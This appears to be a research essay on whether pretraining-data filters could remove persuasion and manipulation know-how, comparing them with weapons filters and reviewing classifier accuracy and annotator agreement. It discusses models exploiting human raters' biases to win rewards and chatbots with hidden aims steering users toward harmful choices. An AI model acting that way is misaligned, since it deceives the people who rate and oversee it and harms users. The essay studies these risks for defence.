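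To see whether such comments affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with small amounts of text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a rate of one token in a thousand, their largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model trained on clean text. After further training on examples of good answers, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points. The models learned an opinion, but nobody tested whether they became better at persuading people. Persuasion know-how in comments would be similarly hard to remove, because a filter that deletes whole documents has to discard the article along with the comment or keep both.

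### Facts and procedures

The study that comes closest to computing the ranking behind S is about mathematics. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and asked which pretraining documents had made particular answers more likely. Retraining a model without each document in turn would settle the matter but cost far too much. They used an approximation called an influence function:

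influence of document x on answer f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on the document, and f is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer. ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. H describes how the training error curves around the current weights, and it adjusts for some weights being easier to shift than others. The document gets a high score if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

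They scored 5 million documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or a linear equation. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent, for the answer.

| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
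|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The models relied on a different sort of document for the reasoning questions. Text or code showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, whereas the documents behind different factual answers were almost unrelated. Individual documents also tended to influence reasoning less than factual answers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure from many examples instead of looking up each result.

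One could class weapons knowledge as factual and persuasion as procedural, though this division may be too simple. Knowing how to sound trustworthy resembles knowing how to find the slope of a line, because a speaker can use the same technique on any subject. If the analogy holds, deleting the documents that contain a particular persuasive argument would do little to stop a model from producing new arguments.

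The distinction between facts and procedures doesn't cleanly separate weapons knowledge from persuasion know-how, because each includes both. A laboratory protocol is a procedure, and a model might learn parts of it from harmless protocols that use the same steps. Persuasion know-how includes facts, such as the result of an experiment on the wording of charity appeals. Procedures also differ in how easily a filter could find them. The method for finding a slope has a standard formula that textbooks and programs repeat, so a filter could search for it, but a novel about a swindler contains no such formula.

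In the study, each document mattered less for reasoning questions than for factual ones, but the influence was not spread more evenly. With the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions, so by the definition of S, reasoning was if anything more concentrated. A document can contribute little in absolute terms and still hold a large share of a small total. Ruis and colleagues suggest that models may need to see a fact many times before they memorise it, which would spread its influence over many documents. They also say the difference may be noise, since the document ranked first for one slope question was about a lunar eclipse.

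The study's sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what the models had read, so it may be missing some of the most influential documents. The two models relied on very different documents for the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.02 between their scores. A developer who used a small model to choose which persuasion texts matter most might therefore choose the wrong ones for a large model. The study gives good reason to think that a model can learn a skill without storing worked answers, but it does not show that skills are diffuse in the sense that matters for a filter. Results on mathematics alone also can't establish how diffuse persuasion would be.

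### Working out what a filter removed

Diffuse knowledge poses a further problem if a model can assemble it from hints. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning finished models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples. In one task, GPT-3.5 learned to predict distances between familiar cities and a place called only "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts it somewhere on a circle on the globe. The distance from a second city narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and the distance from a third usually settles which is right.

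No training example contained more than one distance, and the researchers left out any familiar city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. They then asked the model to identify the hidden cities, such as City 50337, which was Paris. Across five hidden cities, the model named the right one 56 per cent of the time on average without writing out any reasoning, and it could often pick out a typical food of the country as well.

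Another of their tasks is closer to persuasion. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips had to estimate the coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but those trained on the more biased coin consistently gave a higher probability to the larger bias. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4. Learning that confident speakers win people over somewhat more often than hesitant ones is a similar problem, because the tendency is weak and has to be learned from many noisy cases.

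The training sets in these experiments each had thousands of examples, all about a single hidden fact. A pretraining corpus has far more hints, but they are scattered among unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable on complicated problems and doubted that the models of 2024 would show it where safety was at stake. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability may grow with scale, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

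In online debates about filtering, researchers disagree about whether a model could work out the weapons knowledge removed from its training data. Some argue that people worked out every existing weapon without being told how, so a capable enough model that understands science could do the same. On this view, learning ordinary biology well enough implies learning the dangerous part too. Others reply that perhaps no real model learns biology that well, and that nobody has shown a model recovering filtered knowledge this way. A position in between is that a model could re-derive the missing knowledge in principle, but that this would be disproportionately hard if training had left no trace of the pattern.

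O'Brien and colleagues' results somewhat support the case for filtering, since their filtered models did not recover the missing biology from the general knowledge they kept. But these were small models answering directly, so the result is weak evidence about what a much more capable model could recover with time to reason.

A model should be able to re-derive persuasion knowledge more easily than weapons knowledge after filtering. Much of what weapons developers found out depended on how particular materials behaved in the laboratory, and a model cannot work out a growth temperature by reasoning alone if no available text implies it. Ordinary text, however, records many everyday attempts to influence people, often with the response in the next line. To predict dialogue well, a model has to anticipate those responses, even if its training data contains no sales guides.

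The exception is persuasion research with results that people would not guess from common experience, such as which of two similar appeals raises more money. Researchers have to test the appeals on real people, much as they have to measure a microbe's growth temperature in a laboratory, and relatively few documents report the results. If any persuasion know-how is concentrated in few enough documents to filter, it is probably these findings.

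## What text would a persuasion filter target?

A developer could aim a persuasion filter at five kinds of text: guides that teach technique, text written to persuade, stories about manipulation, research on human biases, and text on how raters make mistakes. The last two are probably small enough categories to find, and text about raters is the most directly relevant to rater exploitation. But a model that never saw either would still learn what sways people from other text, such as advertisements, speeches and stories, which are too common and useful to remove entirely. Removing only the manipulative ones would be hard because researchers disagree about what manipulation is, and most definitions depend on facts about the speaker and the listener that the text does not contain.

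### Guides that teach technique

The most obvious target is instructional text, such as sales manuals and guides to social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over passwords, money or access. A model trained without this text could name fewer tactics and produce fewer ready-made scripts, such as one for a caller who poses as technical support to get an employee to read out a security code. Its training data would still include examples of the tactics in use, such as fraudulent emails that create false urgency without explaining the technique.

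A filter would struggle to separate harmful instruction from protective advice, because a book that warns victims has to describe the same tactics as one that trains perpetrators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, opens with ten tactics one person might use on another, including guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). It also mentions self-help books on how people use such tactics to dominate their partners.

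*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) examines text that someone could use word for word to persuade another person. It excludes general information about how to persuade or manipulate. A filter built on its definitions would therefore miss persuasion know-how completely, keeping sales manuals while removing some sales letters.

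Removing instructional text might also achieve less than a developer hopes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with a hidden aim pushed people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Chatbots given only the hidden aim were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. This is weak evidence about filtering, though, because the chatbots may already have learned the strategies in pretraining.

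These guides are only indirectly relevant to rater exploitation. Advice about sounding certain or flattering the listener could help a model win a rater's approval, but advice about closing a sale would not, because the rater has nothing to buy. Skill with one audience also may not carry over to another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate people on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success on one subject did not predict success on another.

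### Text written to persuade

A filter could also target persuasive text itself, such as advertisements, speeches, fundraising letters and campaign leaflets. Pages that exist mainly to sell make up almost 14 per cent of web text by Wettig and colleagues' count, so this filter would remove much more text than any weapons filter described so far. The model would become worse at writing slogans, pitches and speeches, and it would lose many of the arguments that people make for and against policies. It would still learn what persuades people from the manuals and psychology papers.

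Advertisements are only weakly linked to rater exploitation, because they look nothing like an answer to a tax question. At most, a model could learn from them to make claims without caveats.

Removing only manipulative advertising would require agreement about which advertising is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether advertising manipulates people. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising the manipulation of consumer desire, while the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates anyone. Michael Phillips drew on a large body of empirical evidence to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power. People hired to label advertisements for a classifier would probably disagree in the same way.

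### Stories about manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that novels in pretraining data contain examples of manipulation, which a model could learn to imitate. It adds that this material is hard to filter because manipulation can be subtle.

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's loyal friend, makes him suspect his wife, and uses her handkerchief as false evidence against her. The audience hears Iago's plan, watches him carry it out and sees what it does to Othello. Few other texts give the manipulator's reasoning and the victim's response together. A model trained without such stories would have fewer worked examples of one person predicting and steering another's thoughts, though news reports of fraud, court records and forum posts about unhappy relationships would still provide some. Shen and colleagues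 list manipulation datasets drawn from sources including film dialogue, reality television and legal transcripts.

Stories contain almost nothing about raters, but they might help a model learn a more general ability to predict what people believe. A model that can predict what Othello will believe may also be better at predicting what a rater will believe. Carroll and colleagues mention some evidence that language models infer the mental states of the people whose writing they learn from, though other researchers dispute it.

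### Research on human biases

Research on cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make when they rely on mental shortcuts, is much easier to find. El-Sayed and colleagues list several techniques that exploit these errors, and most have a technical name. Anchoring, for example, presents a number first to pull later estimates towards it, and the decoy effect adds a poor third option to make one of the other two look better. A keyword list could catch much of this literature.

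The model would lose the names of the biases and the measurements of their effects. It might not know that changing the default answer on an organ donation form greatly increases registrations, or that patients seem more willing to have an operation when they are told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when they are told it has a 10 per cent death rate. It would still see people using the biases, such as a shop that uses anchoring by printing a crossed-out higher price next to the real one, even if the page doesn't contain the word "anchoring".

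This research is more directly relevant to exploiting raters than sales manuals or novels are, because raters share the biases it describes. But most of it concerns choices about money, health or risk, so a model would have to infer how a finding applies to someone comparing two answers.

### Text on how raters err

The most direct target is text about raters, the people paid to label data. It includes studies of when raters approve wrong answers, companies' instructions to raters, and posts by raters complaining about time limits. Wen and colleagues' paper on RLHF would be an obvious candidate for removal. So would the paper by Carroll and colleagues, who suggest that authoritative wording may fool raters and that chatbots could use emojis to play on their emotions. Many of these documents were written to help developers prevent manipulation.

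This target is small and technical, like weapons text. It is also close to what Chen and colleagues suggest removing, which is papers on how models could deceive their overseers. A model trained without this text would not know in advance that raters work quickly or tend to reward confident answers. It would still know that people in general are busy and trust confident speakers, so it could guess the same about raters.

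It would also still have a reason to find out. Carroll and colleagues describe incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs through it from the system's actions to its reward. For a chatbot trained on ratings, the path is:

answer → rater's belief about the answer → rating → reward

Filtering documents out of the corpus leaves all of these arrows in place and can only remove information that would help the model exploit the path.

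### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A filter for all persuasive text would remove honest arguments along with dishonest ones. To remove only the dishonest ones, a developer needs a definition of manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their definitions into three main groups, all of which have clear counterexamples.

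Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers hypnosis but not guilt trips, since the victim of a guilt trip usually thinks hard about what to do. In an influential version, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. This covers misdirection and framing, but not a teenager's open nagging for a new phone. A looser version counts any influence that does not work through reasons, which would include dressing smartly for a job interview.

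Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or too much attention to something unimportant. This definition fits Iago well, but nagging and emotional blackmail can work without trickery. Its supporters also disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or the manipulator need only think it is. A third approach treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers nagging, but most of its supporters say only that some manipulation is pressure.

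A few philosophers have given up on strictly defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is a cluster of features, none of them necessary, and that cases range from clear manipulation to clearly innocent influence without a sharp boundary. That may well be how people use the word, but a filter needs a boundary because it either removes a document or keeps it.

Definitions written for AI run into similar trouble. El-Sayed and colleagues call a model's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

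1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to damage the independence or quality of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output meets the first condition but works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The researchers acknowledge that this distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. A transcript of one session could contain both kinds of influence, even in the same sentence.

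Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They describe four things that one might include:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as if it is planning or reasoning about how its influence serves a goal.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the attempt to influence them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves people worse off.

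A classifier that scores documents has only their wording to go on. The wording sometimes gives clues to how someone trained a system, what the system is trying to do, what its audience knows and what happens afterwards, but none of these four things is a property of the document.

Several researchers treat covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user does not know about. Shen and colleagues also emphasise hidden aims, but they accept that a hidden aim can be benevolent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good approximate sign of manipulation, but cautions that relying on it sometimes backfires.

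Even a filter that recognised manipulative wording perfectly might miss the text that best changes minds. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot that might have a hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the results did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. These were short conversations with one chatbot, so the finding may not hold for speeches or novels.

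### Three hard cases

A charity sends a letter with the sentence "Without your help, Amina will go hungry tonight." Whether this is manipulation depends on whether Amina exists and how the charity plans to use the money.

| | The organiser will spend the gift on food | The organiser will keep the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Amina is real and hungry | An emotional appeal that many people would accept | A true sentence that serves a hidden aim |
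| Amina does not exist | A deception for a good cause | A fraud |

The letter is the same in all four cases. Checking the facts would not be enough to tell the cases apart, because the organiser can deceive donors with a true sentence. Carroll and colleagues give another example of manipulation by truth, in which someone tells a friend about real, recent crashes to stop them from boarding a plane. Even the honest appeal is open to dispute. It openly asks for money, so it is not hidden influence in any obvious sense, but it relies more on pity than on evidence that this charity uses money well.

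The second case is a doctor who says, "Without this vaccine, you could die this winter." That may be a fair warning for a frail patient of 85, but for a healthy patient of 20 it may be literally true and still cause far more fear than the risk justifies. The doctor's aim matters too, since a doctor who receives a bonus for each vaccination could use the same words. King contrasts an AI model that gives people facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice. In the doctor's warning, the fact itself causes the fear, and the sentence does not give the patient's age or the size of the risk.

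Doctors also cannot avoid framing, because they have to put either the survival rate or the death rate first. Some philosophers conclude that choosing the more effective order is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle one of them to push a rival out of the door on purpose. On this view, two leaflets with identical wording could differ morally if only one writer chose the order to steer the reader.

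The third case is a novel whose narrator, a con man, explains that he never asks for money but waits for his victims to offer it. The passage depicts manipulation and could teach a reader how to do it. But the author is not trying to cheat anyone, and a fraud-prevention leaflet might quote the passage as a warning. The novel may also play on its readers' emotions, and few people would object to that. Carroll and colleagues note that one broad definition of manipulation by AI could wrongly label such a story as harmful.

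The novel shows why the moral question may be the wrong one for a filter. A careful psychology paper manipulates nobody but may teach a model much more about manipulation than a crude, manipulative advertisement would. A developer who cares only about what the model learns could ignore the author's aim and remove any text that improves the model's ability to manipulate. This avoids the dispute over definitions, but the filter would then also target the psychology paper, the novel and effective honest arguments.

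### Why weapons text is easier to agree on

A weapons filter also cannot detect anyone's aim, but it does not need to, because working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen are hazardous whether a terrorist or a vaccine researcher wrote them. The developer only has to judge what a reader could do with them.

There is also broad agreement that the most dangerous instructions should be removed from pretraining data. In May 2026, researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that developers have a common interest in filters for bioweapon protocols, because the filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having such text in its corpus. Some laboratory protocols remain unsettled because they are useful for both harmless and harmful work, but developers can start with the text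 they agree should be removed.

Developers would gladly remove much less persuasion know-how than weapons knowledge. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a writing assistant with a "persuasive tone" setting and a company that sells persuasive text generation. They also note that many people willingly use persuasive services to learn a skill or lose weight. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has customers who want advertisements, speeches and job applications that work. It might agree to remove instructions for defrauding pensioners, but it would lose business by removing everything that teaches persuasion.

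### How official codes and companies treat manipulation

Governments and companies treat manipulation as a serious risk, even though there is no agreed target for a filter. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires these providers always to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers must reduce any risk they find unacceptable.

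In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company was concerned about models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. King calls the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lists manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks as a form of misuse. The company has since added a lower warning level for weapons, but not for manipulation.

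Google describes two types of protection against all three kinds of misuse. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering a model's weights, and deployment measures, such as safety training and monitoring, limit what users can do with the model. Because the category covers misuse, it does not fit rater exploitation, which needs no malicious user. Google also defines the danger by a model's effects on people, which it can measure in experiments with volunteers. Those experiments can show that a model is good at manipulating people, but not which documents it learned this from.

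## Could a classifier recognise manipulative text across a whole corpus?

A classifier could probably find much of the cruder manipulative text in a corpus, but it would also flag a lot of innocent text and miss subtler manipulation. Existing classifiers are very good at separating propaganda articles from other news. They are much worse at finding the manipulative passages within an article or judging whether a conversation is manipulative, and people often disagree about those cases. Persuasive text is also far more common than weapons text, so an equally accurate classifier would miss far more of it.

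### Propaganda in news articles

Researchers have built several large datasets for detecting propaganda. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that used 536 news articles from 49 outlets. A media-monitoring website had classed 13 of the outlets as propagandistic. Professional annotators marked 8,981 passages, about 17 per article, and assigned each to one of 14 techniques, including loaded language, appeals to fear, and straw men (misstating an opponent's view to make it easier to attack).

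In one part of the competition, programs had to find the marked passages. The best had a precision of 57 per cent and a recall of 47 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.52. These figures are approximate because the organisers later found a bug in their scoring software, though they report that the correct ranking was not very different. In the other part, programs had to name the technique used in a marked passage, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. Most programs did fairly well on loaded language and name-calling, which are common and usually take only a few words, but badly on straw men and appeals to popularity.

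The scores also varied from one batch of articles to another. The team that led on the practice articles, with an F1 of 0.53, scored 0.36 on the final articles and ranked 25th, although both batches came from the same outlets. A pretraining corpus would differ from the practice articles much more than the final articles did.

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) report much better results on an easier task. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the same kind of data. Their classifier for whole articles reached an F1 of 0.98. Classifiers that looked for six common techniques in single sentences averaged 0.82, and an attempt to find the exact phrases reached only 0.30.

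The classifier for whole articles was less reliable on text from other sources. The researchers asked three language models to write articles without propaganda, and the classifier flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14 per cent of Llama 3.1's and 25 per cent of Mistral Small 3's. They count these flags as errors, though some of the flagged articles may have been slanted.

The sentence classifiers often judged wording without its context. They flagged "Raw sugar prices are languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language, and a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. A report that fans had called a goalkeeper useless could count as name-calling. A filter that made these mistakes across the web would delete a lot of ordinary journalism.

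### Manipulation in conversation

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on 4,000 film dialogues in *MentalManip*. They define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. They used key phrases and a classifier to pick out dialogues that might be manipulative from a public collection of 220,579 film-script exchanges. Three students then labelled each dialogue, and about 70 per cent were manipulative by majority vote.

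The best classifier was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained on part of the dataset. On dialogues where all three students agreed, it had a precision of 83 per cent and a recall of 84 per cent. These scores are unimpressive given that flagging every dialogue would have produced a precision of 69 per cent and perfect recall. Based on the published figures, the classifier wrongly flagged about 38 per cent of the non-manipulative dialogues. GPT-4 Turbo, a large commercial model given only instructions, flagged 35 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo tended to mistake swearing and rudeness for manipulation.

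Ordinary web pages would probably cause fewer false alarms, because these innocent dialogues had already looked suspicious enough to pass the first selection. But when the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo over the whole film collection and checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged, only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 34 per cent. Its precision on the selected dialogues was 79 per cent. Manipulation is presumably rarer in the full collection, so a larger share of the flags there were wrong.

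Wang and colleagues also compared the dialogues using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. The manipulative dialogues were thoroughly mixed with the innocent ones and had no distinctive vocabulary, like that of virology papers, to set them apart.

Later datasets use more natural speech. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) presents 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with the hesitations and interruptions that film scripts leave out. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses conversations from reality television, which may involve several people. Half of these conversations are manipulative. Both datasets are still very different from raw web text. They contain no product pages, sermons or blog posts, and manipulation is almost certainly much more common in them than on the web.

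A filter that spared honest argument would have to separate rational persuasion from manipulation, and training data for that is scarcer. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, found no dataset with those two labels. She planned to build one with about 1,000 comments of each kind from a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's minds. The research team planned to label the comments itself because the judgements are subtle.

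### How far people agree

Disagreement among the people who label the text limits what a classifier's test score can mean. All three students gave the same answer for 73 per cent of the film dialogues. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.596. Wang and colleagues call this moderate and about what they expected for such a subjective judgement.

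Agreement was lower when annotators had to mark passages. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, studied the labelling for SemEval-2023 Task 3, a later competition. About 40 people marked 23 persuasion techniques in some 1,600 news articles in six languages. Most were media analysts or linguists, and all received training and a 60-page guide. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.342 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance. Agreement between the two senior annotators who resolved disputes was 0.588, still below the usual minimum of 0.667 for reliable data.

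Annotators agreed on some techniques more than others. When two annotators marked nearly the same passage and at least one called it loaded language, they disagreed about the label only 4 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy). With a few exceptions, classifiers also scored best on the techniques that people found easy to label.

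Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute most of these disagreements to annotators who had not followed the guide closely or had let their professional background influence them. If so, subjective judgement may not be the main cause, and better training could make the labels more consistent, giving a classifier clearer examples to learn from.

But the guide makes labels consistent partly by excluding information that matters. It forbade annotators to use background knowledge, and some broke this rule by considering whether a claim was true. Da San Martino and colleagues had also limited their list to techniques that a reader can recognise without looking anything up. Under rules like these, a passage can count as an appeal to fear whether or not the danger is real. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. Annotators can agree that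 it repeats a phrase, but few people would want a filter to remove it.

Labels are also uncertain across persuasion research. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) compared a GPT model's labels with human labels of the strategies people used in conversations about giving to charity. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, and the researchers considered the human labels too noisy to serve as the standard. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that tests of a model's persuasiveness measure success in very different ways. Some use another model's opinion, some use listeners' reports of what they believe, and others use whether someone makes a payment. Shen and colleagues point out that most datasets for detecting manipulation have never been checked against real changes in belief. A high score on these datasets shows that a classifier agrees with the annotators, who may be wrong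 about what influences people.

### Why the scores are hard to compare with weapons scores

Chen and colleagues' best weapons classifiers had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96, slightly below the 0.98 for propaganda articles. F1 depends heavily on how much of the test set is on target, so these scores don't show that propaganda is easier to find on the web. Flagging every film dialogue would score 0.82, only slightly below the best classifier's 0.83, but flagging every document in a set where one in 500 was on target would score 0.004.

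Wang and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which averages the F1 for manipulative dialogues with the F1 for non-manipulative ones. Their best macro F1 was 0.73, while flagging every dialogue as manipulative would score about 0.41. Neither figure is directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' scores, because either the calculations or the mixtures of text differ.

How much a classifier's test results show also depends on the harmless examples used. The weapons classifiers had to tell dangerous documents from harmless chemistry and biology, the confusion a weapons filter most needs to avoid. The propaganda classifier had to tell propaganda from other news. A persuasion filter would also need to handle novels, advertisements, psychology papers and boiler forums, and a test on news articles gives little idea of how it would treat them.

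### How errors add up across a corpus

Recall and the false-positive rate, the share of innocent text that a filter wrongly removes, are more useful than F1 for predicting what a filter would do. Suppose that a share p of the corpus is on target, the filter has recall r, and its false-positive rate is f. Then:

- share of the corpus removed = rp + f(1 − p)
- target text left behind, as a share of the original corpus = (1 − r)p
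- precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies these formulas to a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used for each model. The values of p, r and f are invented for illustration. The last column shows a persuasion filter with the same recall and false-positive rate as the weapons filter.

| | Weapons filter | Persuasion filter | Better persuasion filter |
|---|---|---|---|
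| On target (p) | 0.2% | 15% | 15% |
| Recall (r) | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Share of corpus removed | 1.2% | 20.5% | 15.1% |
| Precision | 16% | 59% | 94% |
| Innocent text removed | 5.5 billion tokens | 46.8 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Target text left behind | 0.01% of corpus | 3% | 0.75% |
| Target tokens left behind | 55 million | 16.5 billion | 4.1 billion |

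The first persuasion filter has much higher precision than the weapons filter, meaning that a larger share of the text it flags is target text, although it makes more errors of both kinds. It removes more than eight times as much innocent text and leaves 300 times as much target text behind. Its precision is higher only because its target text makes up a much larger share of the corpus.

The better persuasion filter removes slightly less harmless text than the weapons filter, but it leaves 75 times as much target text because the corpus originally contained 75 times as much. At 100,000 tokens per book, 4.1 billion tokens is about 41,000 books.

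These numbers may overstate how well the persuasion filter would work. The 10 per cent false-positive rate is well below the 38 per cent for the best film-dialogue classifier. If the same 15 per cent of the corpus were target text, a filter with that classifier's error rates would remove about 45 per cent of the corpus and miss target text making up another 2.5 per cent. Ordinary pages should be easier to judge than those dialogues, but nobody knows by how much.

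Some missed tokens matter more than others, and the 55 million missed tokens of weapons text might include the most important protocol. But if persuasion know-how is spread across many texts, billions of missed tokens would give a model plenty of examples to learn from.

### What a better classifier would fix

Many of these results come from small or old models, and a current model would probably do better. If it read the whole page, it could recognise that a reporter was quoting the insult to the goalkeeper. Jose and colleagues also think more context would improve their sentence classifiers. A developer could use a large model to label a sample, then train a classifier that needs less compute on those labels, but would still have to check the filter by pretraining a model, as Chen and colleagues did.

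Better recognition would also help with subtle manipulation. Current classifiers are best at spotting loaded language and insults, so a filter built on them would probably remove crude appeals and leave more skilful ones. That would make it a poor way to prevent rater exploitation, because raters are less likely to notice skilful appeals.

Even a more accurate classifier would depend on its annotators' definition of manipulation. If they label every appeal to pity as manipulative, the classifier will learn to remove them all, but it will have to guess if they label only the dishonest ones, because the charity's letter about Amina reads the same whether or not it is honest.

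A developer could avoid the guesswork by defining manipulative text only by its wording, as the propaganda researchers did. The classifier could then be very accurate, but it would remove honest appeals that use the same wording as dishonest ones.

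## What else would such a filter remove?

A persuasion filter would mistakenly delete some useful non-persuasive text, and it would also delete persuasive text that teaches the model something worth knowing. Researchers have measured the first kind of loss for offensive-language filters, which removed text by and about minorities more often than other text. There is less evidence on the second kind. It suggests that a model can do without advertisements more easily than without opinion writing, but the tests leave out most of the abilities that persuasive text might teach, such as negotiating or spotting a scam.

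### Word lists and toxicity filters

C4 is a corpus of cleaned-up web pages from Common Crawl. Its makers removed every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by their wording. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

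The list also removed documents in some dialects of English far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate each document's dialect from its wording. They found that the list had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about subjects such as the law on same-sex marriage.

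A trained classifier can avoid the crudest of these mistakes, but it makes others. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API. This public tool scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be rude or disrespectful. The table shows the results at three thresholds. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of an offensive passage was itself offensive, as judged by the same tool.

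| Documents removed if they scored above | Share of C4 kept | Error on the least offensive text | Error on the most offensive text | Chance of an offensive continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 41% |

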